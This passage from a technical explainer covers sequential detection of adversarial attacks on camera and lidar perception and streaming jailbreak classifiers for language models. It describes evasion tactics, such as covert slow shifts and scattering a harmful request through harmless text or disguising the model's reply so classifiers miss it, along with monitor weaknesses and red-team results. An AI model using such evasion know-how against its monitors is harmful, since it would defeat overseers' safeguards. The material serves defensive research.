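Designing a CUSUM for the wrong shift can make detection take almost seven times as long, although it is still much faster than a single-frame threshold. The effect is also asymmetric. If the designer expects too strong an attack, a weak one may take a very long time to detect, whereas a strong attack still triggers an alarm quickly.

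Betting on a mixture of shifts avoids the need to guess one. Each gambler splits the £1 into four parts of 25p and bets one part on each of the four shifts in the table. The bets are still fair, so the guarantee against false alarms doesn't change. If one of the four shifts is correct, that quarter of the money grows as fast as before, but it has to grow four times as much to reach the threshold. By the first-order formula, the extra delay is at most log(4)/D, or about 3 frames for a shift of 1 and 44 frames for a shift of 0.25. For the weak attack, 44 frames is much shorter than the extra minute a wrong guess adds.

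*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes the same approach for general families of distributions. The number of candidates the mixture needs depends on the threshold and on how far apart normal and attacked data are. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers a whole interval of possible means for bell-curve data. It lists every rational number in the interval and gives the mth number a weight of 2^−m, so the weights add up to 1. This weighting reduces the mth candidate's evidence by m·log(2) units, which is small near the top of the list but large further down.

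These mixtures still require a formula for p₀ and p₁. For many detectors, such as one that measures image reconstruction error, there is no reason to expect a bell curve. An e-process is a betting record that needs less information: the bets only have to be fair or unfavourable under every distribution that the designer considers normal. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the designer knows only that normal scores average at most 0.1. A gambler can multiply the money at each frame by:

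1 + 2(x − 0.1)

In normal operation the average multiplier is at most 1, whatever shape the distribution has. A score of 0.05 reduces the money by 10 percent, and a score of 0.4 increases it by 60 percent. If attacked frames all score around 0.4, the money grows from £1 to £72,000 in about 24 frames.

By Ville's inequality, if the bets are fair or unfavourable, the chance that such a gambler's £1 ever grows to £1/α is at most α. A gambler who stops on reaching £1/α has at most £1 on average, so at most a fraction α of gamblers can reach that sum. A system that raises an alarm at £100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long it runs or how often someone checks the total.

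A single gambler who starts betting when the system starts has the same weakness as Wald's test, because hours of normal frames can leave almost nothing to bet with when an attack begins. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo therefore start a new bet at every input in *E-detectors* (2022). They no longer limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and instead guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms. Keeping the original limit would require dividing a fixed stake among all possible starting times, so later bets would be smaller and the detection delay would grow with the logarithm of the system's running time. According to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors appear to have been the first detectors with a provable limit on false alarms for many problems in which the shape of the distribution is unknown.

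### When normal inputs change or depend on each other

Accumulation adds up calibration errors as well as evidence. If a new stretch of road raises the average normal score from 0 to 0.1, one tenth of a standard deviation, CUSUM's mean time between false alarms falls from an hour to about 11 minutes. The single-frame detector's mean time falls only to about 39 minutes. An engineer who isn't sure of the distribution of normal scores may therefore have to raise the CUSUM threshold, which slows detection.

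Most researchers fix the false-alarm rate for one distribution of normal inputs and minimise the detection delay for every possible change. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) suggests a different approach when the distribution of normal inputs is uncertain: fix the delay for one change and minimise the false-alarm rate over the possible distributions. This suits a braking car, where the physics of the approach determines how much delay is acceptable.

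Correlation between frames is a more serious problem for a camera. Successive images are 50 milliseconds apart, so glare that raises the score in one frame usually raises it in the next, and CUSUM counts the same cause many times. If successive normal scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further frame, the mean time between false alarms drops from an hour to well under a minute, by a rough calculation. Each score still follows N(0,1), so checking the scores individually would not reveal the correlation.

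In the betting argument, correlation between frames makes the bets favourable to the gambler. A gambler who has just seen glare can expect a high score next, so the ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) no longer averages 1 given the frames already seen. Using probabilities that account for those frames makes the bets fair again, but this needs a good model of how normal scores change over time. Ramdas's definition of an e-detector doesn't assume independence, but the designer still has to construct bets that satisfy it. Likewise, in the [0,1] example above, the average normal score must stay at or below 0.1 even immediately after a high one.

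The mean time between false alarms is also a less useful measure when frames are correlated, because false alarms can cluster. An average of one an hour might mean twenty in one minute followed by most of a day without any. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes the measure as acceptable when observations are independent and follow the same distribution, but not necessarily otherwise.

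Recent methods relax some of these assumptions but don't always keep the guarantees. Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability*, monitor data with many variables by comparing the older and newer halves of a moving window. They measure the distance between the halves along many random directions, add the average distance to a running total, and raise an alarm if the total grows faster than a fitted distribution predicts. In their tests, this reduced false alarms by at least 48 percent on average compared with popular alternatives. However, they say the threshold does not guarantee a particular error rate, partly because successive windows overlap. A slow attack could also be hard to catch, because the older half would soon contain attacked data too.

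In *Quickest Detection with Rough Path Signatures*, Wang and Chakraborty (2026) address signals with long memory, in which the current value depends on much of the past. Their detector summarises the signal's path so far as a list of numbers, called a signature, and raises an alarm when a weighted sum of those numbers crosses a threshold. They also consider the worst case over a set of possible normal and changed signals, including signals that an attacker has slightly altered. In simulations with memoryless noise, the detector performed about as well as CUSUM. With long-memory noise, it performed better than CUSUM and remained robust to altered signals. Because the noise was simulated, these results provide little evidence about camera scores.

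### When the attacker avoids a lasting change

The delay formula applies to attacks that continue until the alarm. An attacker who needs only ten frames can stop well before the 19 frames CUSUM takes on average to raise one. Ten frames with a shift of 1 add about 5 units to W, less than half of the 10.5 required, so most such attacks go undetected. An attack that needs only one frame, such as the one on the face-recognition lock, is even less likely to cause an alarm unless that frame has a very unusual score.

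Attackers can also leave gaps between altered frames. If they alter every third frame, the altered frame adds half a unit on average and the two clean frames together subtract one unit. W keeps returning to zero, and the alarm takes about 510 frames, or 26 seconds. By then the attacker has altered about 170 frames, compared with 19 in a continuous attack. A CUSUM designed for a shift of one third, the average over all the frames, would need only about 130 frames, so a mixture that includes weak shifts helps against this attack too. Gaps also make the attack less effective because, in the braking example, two frames out of three would give the controller a sound distance estimate.

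An attacker can also keep the change permanent but make it very small. Ramtin and colleagues analyse an attacker who knows γ, the required time between false alarms, and chooses the attacked distribution to suit it. If the attacker reduces D in proportion to 1/γ, the detection delay grows in proportion to γ instead of log(γ). For bell curves, this means a shift in proportion to 1/√γ. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) studies the same strategy for signals that vary continuously, where exact formulas for CUSUM already exist.

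In the running example, 1/√72,000 is a shift of about 0.0037. Even a CUSUM designed for that shift would take about 34 minutes to raise an alarm. False alarms would come about an hour apart, so an alarm would be only weak evidence of an attack. A stricter rule would not help, because the attacker would respond with a smaller shift and gain even more time.

The time gained is useful only if such a small change can do harm. Ramtin and colleagues therefore calculate the total damage before the alarm. If damage per frame is proportional to the shift, an attack with a shift of 1 does 19 units of damage in 19 frames, while a shift of 0.0037 does about 150 units over 34 minutes. The larger total could matter if the attacker is stealing a little electricity or slowly wearing out a pump. The smaller shift would not make the braking car crash, because the car reaches the obstacle within seconds and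 the distance estimate has to be wrong by metres in that time.

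## Accumulated evidence in a driving loop

The CUSUM delays calculated above assume that the designer knows how normal and attacked scores are distributed, and that successive scores are independent. Neither assumption holds for a camera on a moving car. Cai and colleagues at Vanderbilt University dealt with the first problem in their detector for the simulated braking car by comparing each frame with held-out normal images. Successive scores are still dependent, and the detector's way of collecting evidence within a frame makes this problem worse.

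### From one frame to a running total

The detector is built around a variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder compresses each image into one list of numbers, called a code, and rebuilds the image from it. A variational autoencoder produces a bell curve of plausible codes, so the software can pick several at random and rebuild the image from each. Cai and colleagues trained the autoencoder together with the network that estimates the distance, so that images with different estimated distances have different kinds of code.

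This joint training helps expose the attack. Suppose the stopped car is 20 m away and an altered frame raises the estimated distance to 40 m. A person would see almost no difference in the image, but its codes now come from the region that the network uses for more distant cars. The images redrawn from those codes show a car that is too small and too far away, so they match the camera image poorly.

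The detector redraws each frame x a total of N times and scores each redrawn image x̂ₖ by its squared difference from the frame:

αₖ = ‖x − x̂ₖ‖²

It then compares each score with those of the held-out images, called calibration images, to get a conformal p-value, pₖ.

A martingale test combines the N p-values into one number:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε

A martingale behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. For a fixed ε, each p-value multiplies the money by ε p^(ε−1). With ε at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 reduces it by 29 percent. If the p-values of normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is 1. The integral splits the starting money across all values of ε, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

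Finally, CUSUM adds up the logarithm of M from frame to frame:

Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ₋₁ − δ )

The detector raises an alarm when the total S passes a threshold τ. The constant δ keeps S near zero during normal driving. The published formula adds M itself, but M becomes so large during an attack that Cai and colleagues used its logarithm in their experiments.

One of their settings is N = 10, δ = 12 and τ = 80. If there were 2,040 calibration images and only two scored as high as each image redrawn from the altered frame, all ten p-values would be about 0.001. Log M would then be about 38, and S would rise by about 26. Three more frames like this would take S past 80. In a normal frame with ten p-values of 0.5, log M is about −1.6, so S falls by nearly 14, and two such frames cancel one suspicious frame.

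The formula uses M from the previous frame, so evidence from each frame counts only when the next one arrives, 50 milliseconds later. The formula also fails if a redrawn image scores higher than every calibration image, because the p-value is then zero and M is infinite. The usual fix is to count the new image as one of the calibration images, which keeps every p-value above zero.

### The braking experiment

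Cai and colleagues simulated 100 normal approaches and 100 attacked ones, in which the attack began at a random moment between 1 and 3 seconds into the run. None of the six combinations of settings they tried produced a false alarm or missed an attack.

| Redrawn images per frame (N) | δ | τ | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 frame |
| 5 | 7 | 23 | 4 frames |
| 10 | 10 | 62 | 4 frames |
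| 10 | 12 | 80 | 6 frames |
| 20 | 18 | 120 | 3 frames |
| 20 | 20 | 280 | 9 frames |

An average delay of one frame is the shortest the formula allows, so with the first setting, the first altered frame was enough to trigger the alarm. The attacks were evidently very easy to detect. They all aimed for an estimate of 100 m, and Cai and colleagues report that the p-values fell almost to zero. An attack that shifted the estimate by a few metres would probably leave a much smaller mismatch in the redrawn images. Accumulating evidence matters most for such weak attacks, but the experiment didn't include any.

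The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a hundred approaches of about 7 seconds each add up to less than 12 minutes of driving. A detector that raises no false alarms in that time could still have a true rate as high as about 15 an hour, at 95 percent confidence. If an emergency-braking system runs the detector only when there is a car ahead, the more useful limit is about 3 false alarms per 100 approaches. The same 3 percent limit applies to missed attacks.

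The two settings with 20 redrawn images take 76 milliseconds per frame, which is also too slow for this camera. If the detector skipped every second frame to keep up, the average delay of 9 frames would become roughly 18, or 0.9 seconds. That computer can therefore achieve the delays in the table only with 5 or 10 redrawn images.

The attacker in these runs did not know about the detector, and Cai and colleagues left attacks designed to evade it for future work.

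### Whether redrawn images are separate evidence

The bets in the martingale test are fair only if the p-values from a normal frame are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues claimed they are, because the software picks each code independently from the same bell curve. However, the bell curve depends on the frame, so if glare makes a frame hard to redraw, all ten attempts will probably be poor.

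Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, dropped the claim. They state that the p-values are neither independent nor uniformly distributed, because the redrawn images depend on the input and are distributed differently from the calibration images. They still use the martingale, arguing that unfamiliar frames produce many small p-values and normal frames do not. This is a reasonable way to build a score, but it gives up the guarantee against false alarms.

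Suppose, as a worst case, that the ten redrawn images are nearly identical, and so are their p-values. About one normal frame in 100 has a p-value of 0.01 or less, or one every 5 seconds at 20 frames a second. A p-value of 0.01 gives a log M of about 1.5 if it is counted once and 19 if it is counted ten times. If the bets were fair, a log M of 19 or more would occur in at most one normal frame in 180 million.

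The settings also suggest that the bets are far from fair. With fair bets, a threshold of 11.2 would limit false alarms to one an hour, even with δ at zero, and a threshold of 80 would keep them more than 10²⁵ years apart. If Cai and colleagues could have relied on the theory, they would have had no reason to choose such a high threshold or to subtract 12 at every frame. In the companion study, Cai and Koutsoukos say they found δ and τ with a simple search for settings that gave an acceptable delay, apparently on the same runs they report results for. The error counts may therefore be somewhat too low.

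Redrawing an image more times reduces the randomness from picking codes but adds no new information about the scene. The companion study's results are consistent with this. Among its settings with no false alarms, the average delay was 19.8 frames with 5 redrawn images and 18.5 frames with 20, which took four times the computation.

### Slowly increasing rain

Gradually increasing rain is a better test of accumulation than the strong attack on the distance estimate. The simulator measures rain on a scale from 0 to 100, and Cai and Koutsoukos trained their networks on values from 0 to 20. They then simulated 200 approaches. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 and exceeded it in 92.

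The autoencoder detector took between 17.6 and 19.8 frames on average to raise an alarm, counted from the moment the rain passed 20. It detected all 92 cases and raised at most two false alarms in the 108 normal runs, depending on the settings. The delay is much longer than in the attack experiment, partly because the change is gradual. After 18 frames, the rain has risen by only 2 to 9 points, and rain at 22 looks much like rain at 20.

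In the later version of the study, Cai and Koutsoukos report that the martingale values of familiar and unfamiliar frames overlapped by about 32 percent. A threshold on single frames would therefore have caused many false alarms, but with CUSUM there were almost none.

They also tested a second detector, which collects evidence from successive frames. It uses deep support vector data description (SVDD), a network trained to map normal images close to a single point, and scores each frame by its squared distance from that point. Because SVDD cannot redraw images, the martingale combines the p-values of the last N frames. The detector raises an alarm when the martingale passes a threshold, without using CUSUM.

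Average delays for this detector ranged from 12 to 21 frames, again with at most two false alarms and no misses. Among settings with no false alarms, the delay fell from 17.8 frames with a window of 10 to 13.3 with a window of 20. The thresholds also differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but new frames appear to provide more information than repeated samples drawn from the same frame.

SVDD is also much faster. It takes a little over 2 milliseconds per frame whatever the length of the window, because the software only adds the newest p-value and removes the oldest. On a newer computer, the autoencoder took about 15, 31 and 65 milliseconds for 5, 10 and 20 redrawn images, so 20 was still too slow. Comparing each frame directly with the 8,160 training images took about 2 seconds.

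Successive frames are not independent either. Cai and Koutsoukos warn that the martingale would keep growing during normal driving if it included every frame since the start, so they use a window. They found that the correlation between scores fell below 0.1 only over more than nine frames. They therefore chose windows of at least ten frames, but most of the frames in a ten-frame window are closer together than that. A longer window contains more varied frames, but they are still far from independent.

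Another weakness is that the detectors respond to anything unfamiliar in the image, such as the speed-limit sign that raised the score in a normal run, even if it has no effect on the distance estimate. To address this, Cai and Koutsoukos used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the model's output, to give less weight to differences in unimportant pixels. This reduced the sign's effect in the illustrated run, but across all the settings they compared, the number of false alarms hardly changed and the autoencoder's delay rose to between 21 and 24 frames. They consider the longer delay appropriate because rain just above the training range barely affects the distance estimate.

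### Painted lines and real roads

The companion study also tests an attack that someone could carry out on a real road. It targets a driving model, supplied with the CARLA simulator, that controls the steering, accelerator and brake directly from camera images. Two black lines painted across a right-hand corner can make the car leave its lane. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 simulations with the lines at different positions and angles. The car crashed in 69 of them, and the detector raised an alarm in all 105.

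The other 36 alarms occurred during an attack, so they are not false alarms in the usual sense. But they would have triggered the fallback in runs where the car did not crash even without it. Distinguishing harmful attacks from harmless ones using only the images is an open question, according to Cai and Koutsoukos.

It is also unclear how specific the alarm was to attacks. The detector was trained on 506 images of normal corners and calibrated on 127 more, all taken at noon in clear or cloudy weather. Skid marks or fresh tar might raise the score as much as the attacker's lines did, but the tests didn't include any harmless markings. Cai and Koutsoukos show a normal run in which the score stayed low, but they don't report a false-alarm rate for this task or how long before the crashes the alarms came.

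The later version adds recordings from a real car, from a data set published by Ford. The networks learned from a cloudy motorway drive, and the unfamiliar recordings came from sunny residential streets. Across 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar recordings of 20 seconds each, the method raised no false alarms and missed at most one unfamiliar recording. Delays ranged from 10 to 16 frames, or 1.4 to 2.3 seconds at the camera's 7 frames a second. The method can therefore work on real images, but a sunny residential street is very different from a cloudy motorway, and the recordings contained no attack. The car's movements were also fixed in advance, so an alarm couldn't change what happened next.

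### Voting over video frames

The Vanderbilt detectors check whether each frame as a whole looks familiar. Other researchers follow a single object through the video. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) extends VisionGuard to do this. The detector changes each image's brightness instead of compressing it, which works better against stickers, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. It then takes a majority vote over the most recent frames that show the same sign.

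They tested it by walking towards real stop, yield and speed-limit signs, with and without stickers, while filming with a smartphone. The videos lasted about 12 seconds at 30 frames a second. The table shows the percentage of frames that the detector labelled correctly for one of the two classifiers they tested.

| Sign | Current frame only | Vote over 30 past frames | Vote over all past frames |
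|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop | 87.4 | 90.4 | 93.0 |
| Clean speed limit | 85.4 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| Clean yield | 92.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop with stickers | 97.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Speed limit with stickers | 95.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Yield with stickers | 86.3 | 90.2 | 83.3 |

Voting usually helped, but much less than it would have if errors were independent from frame to frame. With independent errors, a detector that is right 87.4 percent of the time would get a 30-frame vote wrong less than once in 100,000 frames. In the test, the vote was wrong on nearly 10 percent of frames with a clean stop sign. A detector that misjudges a sign tends to do so in many successive frames, so the vote is wrong too.

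Kaur and colleagues give a formula for how many past frames are enough to guarantee that voting beats a single frame, if errors are independent and p is the single-frame accuracy:

L > 2 [ ln 2 − ln(1 − p) ] / (2p − 1)²

This gives 10 frames for an accuracy of 90 percent and 81 frames for 60 percent. (The examples printed beside the paper's graph are half these values.) The formula is very cautious, since a vote over three frames would raise the accuracy from 90 to 97.2 percent if errors were independent. It is more important that p is above one half. A rival detector, designed for digital noise, recognised only 34 percent of frames showing a speed-limit sign with stickers, and voting over all past frames reduced this to 11.2 percent.

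The check takes 18 milliseconds per image and the vote takes a few microseconds, so speed isn't a serious obstacle. Neither figure includes the time taken to track a sign from frame to frame, and the study assumes this tracking works perfectly.

### Comparing frames with expected motion

Voting treats each frame as another piece of evidence on the same question. A detector can also use the order of the frames, because objects move predictably and a video should be consistent from one frame to the next.

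*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame, to predict the current frame from earlier ones. It then runs the model on both the predicted frame and the real one. A fragile digital alteration is unlikely to survive the prediction, so the two outputs differ. The paper reports detection times of 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. At 20 frames a second, the fastest cases finish before the next frame arrives and the slowest take eight frames. The tests used small digital alterations. A sticker on a sign moves with the sign, so the predicted frame would probably contain it too and the outputs would agree.

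PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) introduced in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, checks whether an object's motion matches its label. Object-detection software draws a box around each object and labels it. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) explains that PercepGuard feeds the sequence of boxes to a second network, which predicts the class from the motion and shape of the boxes alone. If the camera model labels an object a pedestrian but its boxes move and change shape like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. The evidence from the boxes is largely separate from the pixels the attacker altered.

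In real-world tests with adversarial patterns shown on displays or projected onto objects, Man and colleagues detected 96 percent of attacks on average. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on drones that follow a target by camera, quotes PercepGuard's original results as 99.0 percent detection with 5.0 percent false alarms. At that rate, a car would raise an average of one false alarm for every 20 objects it tracks, and it could track that many within a minute on a busy street.

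Independent tests gave weaker results. *Fight Fire with Fire* built 147 sequences in which the model labels a car as a pedestrian. On these, PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.78 out of 1. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attack shifted the boxes slightly to mislead the software that predicts where other vehicles will go. PercepGuard detected it in only 4 of 400 scenes, because the labels were still correct and the motion did little to contradict them. PercepGuard would also have difficulty telling stop signs from speed-limit signs, because both stand still and their boxes change in similar ways as the car approaches. *FlyTrap* reports that an attack designed to evade PercepGuard reduced detection to 2.8 percent.

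A related check works on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. An attacker can fire false pulses to make a car appear where there is none. The method in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts where objects should be from their earlier motion and compares the prediction with what the lidar software detects. A false car that appears suddenly has no earlier motion from which to predict its position. The prototype had a detection success rate of 98 percent and a recall of 91 percent, and processed 41 scans a second.

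### More kinds of evidence in newer detectors

Later detectors check more of the scene. *VOGUES* describes a system that estimates an object's components and uses a second network to check that they behave consistently over time. An attacker therefore has to produce a false object whose components also move correctly. In physical and digital tests, the system detected 96.78 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 3.29 percent. PercepGuard's reported false-positive rate was somewhat higher, at 5 percent, but the two studies used different tests.

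Large language models can compare frames more flexibly. In a case study from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a driving agent based on a language model receives seven frames of data. The first three contain a stop sign, and from the fourth onwards an attacker changes its label to a speed-limit sign. The agent detects the change without a rule written for that particular attack, but only because the first three frames are clean. If stickers had caused the sign to be mislabelled from the first frame, there would have been no change to detect. The vote used by Kaur and colleagues can still catch a sign that looks wrong in every frame.

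*AD²* (2026) uses three cameras with overlapping views, facing left, ahead and right, and trains a classifier to recognise inconsistencies between the cameras and between successive frames. Comparing cameras can reveal an inconsistency without waiting for more frames. An attacker who alters the data from one camera would have to alter the others to match. Paint on the road is harder to catch this way, because every camera that can see it records the same lines, frame after frame.

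## Screening language-model text as it arrives

A language-model service can hold a reply on its servers until its detector has finished, whereas a car keeps moving while its detector collects evidence. The service can therefore collect evidence over many words and still act before the user sees any of them. The main drawback is that the user has to wait.

The main attack on a language-model service is the jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with building a weapon. The prompt arrives complete, so a classifier can read all of it before the model starts to answer. But the model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most chat services stream the reply, showing each token as soon as the model produces it.

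*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between gated output, which makes every user wait for the whole reply, and a passive monitor, which may let users read unsafe text before it raises an alarm. A service can compromise by holding back only the newest tokens. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the service shows each one 20 tokens late, the user waits an extra 0.4 seconds, and nothing unsafe reaches the screen as long as the detector reacts within 20 tokens.

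A false alarm that cuts a reply off halfway is usually just annoying. The first few words of harmful instructions are rarely enough to act on, so an alarm that comes a few tokens late can still prevent most of the harm.

### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses detectors called Constitutional Classifiers to screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained on synthetic conversations, using a written set of rules (the "constitution") about permitted and forbidden content.

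Sharma and colleagues introduced constitutional classifiers in 2025, using one classifier to screen the prompt and another to screen the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pair added 23 percent to the computation and refused 0.38 percent of real queries, which limited where Anthropic could use them.

Cunningham and colleagues found two general weaknesses in the design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, where the prompt classifier didn't detect it. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, and the reply classifier, which was not given the prompt, would not flag it.

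These disguises usually make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent, and another cut it to 49 percent. Cunningham and colleagues were concerned by this difference because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

An exchange classifier reads the prompt, then checks the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. It uses about 50 percent more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers because a larger model reads the reply.

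### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A cheap one reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a better, more expensive one. The average cost per exchange is:

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of compute used by the first and second classifiers, and f is the share of exchanges that the first one passes on. In the first cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f was about 10 percent, so the total was about 0.43 c₂. The first classifier accounted for 77 percent of that, so the obvious next step was to reduce the compute it used.

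They replaced it with a linear probe. The probe takes the protected model's internal features at each token, known as activations, multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

where aₜ is the list of activations at token t, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high score zₜ means that the exchange looks harmful at that point. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no work. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

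In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

It refuses if the result is too high. During a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage. With c₁ close to zero, the formula gives 0.055 c₂, about an eighth of the compute used by the first cascade, which agrees with the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

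The system refused 0.05 percent of queries, or roughly one for every 110 exchanges that the probe passed on to the better classifier. The probe's frequent false alarms are tolerable because they only use extra computation. Missing an attack is more serious, because the better classifier never checks exchanges that the probe doesn't pass on.

The combined score also works better than either part alone. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe seems to pick up signs of attack that the classifier misses.

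OpenAI described a similar arrangement in 2025 for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk topic such as biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then examines the conversations that do. Anthropic's first-stage probe checks for signs of a jailbreak rather than for a high-risk topic.

### Averaging over a window of tokens

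The score for a single token is noisy. The name of a poison, for example, might raise it sharply in a harmless history lesson. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average score over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

Suppose harmless tokens normally score −4, harmful ones score +4, and the detector raises an alarm when the average over the window is above zero. For each window length, the table shows the delay and how high a single stray score in harmless text must be to cause a false alarm.

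| Window (M) | Harmful tokens before the alarm | Stray score that causes a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | above 0 |
| 4 | 3 | above 12 |
| 16 | 9 | above 60 |
| 64 | 33 | above 252 |

A longer window makes false alarms from stray scores less likely but delays the alarm. It can also miss short harmful passages. In this example, a 32-token passage would never trigger the alarm with a 64-token window. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results with windows of about 16 tokens, and longer windows performed worse.

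In operation, they use an exponential moving average instead, which gives older tokens gradually less weight:

sₜ = (1 − a) · sₜ₋₁ + a · zₜ

The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores fade. This method stores only one number, as CUSUM does, but it can't add up a weak signal over a long reply the way CUSUM can, because earlier scores fade.

Training the probe raises another problem because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful reply may begin with a harmless paragraph. If a harmless reply has the same opening, ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would learn to give it a score in between.

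Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a weight in training that depends on its current score:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The sum runs over all tokens s in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. In a harmful reply, most of the weight falls on the dangerous passage, so the label has little effect on the opening's scores. In a harmless reply, most of the weight falls on the most suspicious-looking tokens, and the probe learns to score them lower. This suits a streaming detector, since one high score is enough to interrupt a harmless reply. In tests, the probe let through the fewest attacks when it used both averaging and weighting, and the most when it used neither.

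### Paying people to break the system

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by inviting people to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. Participants received access to the protected model and eight questions about weapons. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight, for maximum rewards ranging from $25,000 to $35,000. Language models graded each answer against a checklist. An answer counted as a success if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer, and a method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

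The table compares four designs. Anthropic rebuilt the 2025 design for this comparison, and each cost is a percentage of the cost of running the rebuilt version's classifiers.

| Design | Relative cost | Refusals in real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
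| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. They had found four methods for getting answers to all eight questions from the rebuilt 2025 design, taking an average of 27 hours per method.

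The result for the final system is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system were as easy to break as the old design, 198,000 attempts would reveal about four vulnerabilities on average, but by a rough calculation they would still reveal one or none about 12 percent of the time.

Combining the three newer designs gives a clearer result, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Reading the prompt and reply together therefore probably helps, although the designs also differed in other ways. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns, and attempts by the same person are not independent.

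The participants may also have been less capable than the best attackers. They found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade either, but experts outside the reward programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through, however good the classifier was.

The original 2025 system's 23 percent is a share of the computation needed to run the model, while the final system's 3.5 percent is a share of the computation used by the older classifiers, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If the rebuilt classifiers also added 23 percent, the final system would add about 0.8 percent, but this is a rough estimate because the two systems protected different models.

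Refusals fell from 0.38 percent in the original system to 0.05 percent in the final one, but the rebuilt version of the old design already refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the reduction came before the new techniques were added. The final system refuses slightly more queries than the first cascade, possibly because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The published rate doesn't show how many refusals were mistaken.

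### How quickly streaming guards react

Several groups have released streaming guards, detectors that score a reply token by token. Anyone can run them with open models, so researchers can compare them directly.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) introduced Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate language model that labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" covers text whose harmfulness depends on context, and the operator decides whether to treat it as unsafe. The guard normally waits for two unsafe tokens in a row to avoid false alarms from isolated tokens.

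*SingProbe Technical Report* (Sing Team, Ant Group, 2026) describes a probe that is closer to Anthropic's. SingProbe reads activations from three layers of the protected model and uses a small network to score the reply. The team released versions for 29 open models.

*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) proposes ToRA, a method that sends each token through the upper half of the protected model a second time, with small adjustments that turn those layers into a safety classifier. The two passes share weights and the stored record of earlier tokens, so the second adds little time.

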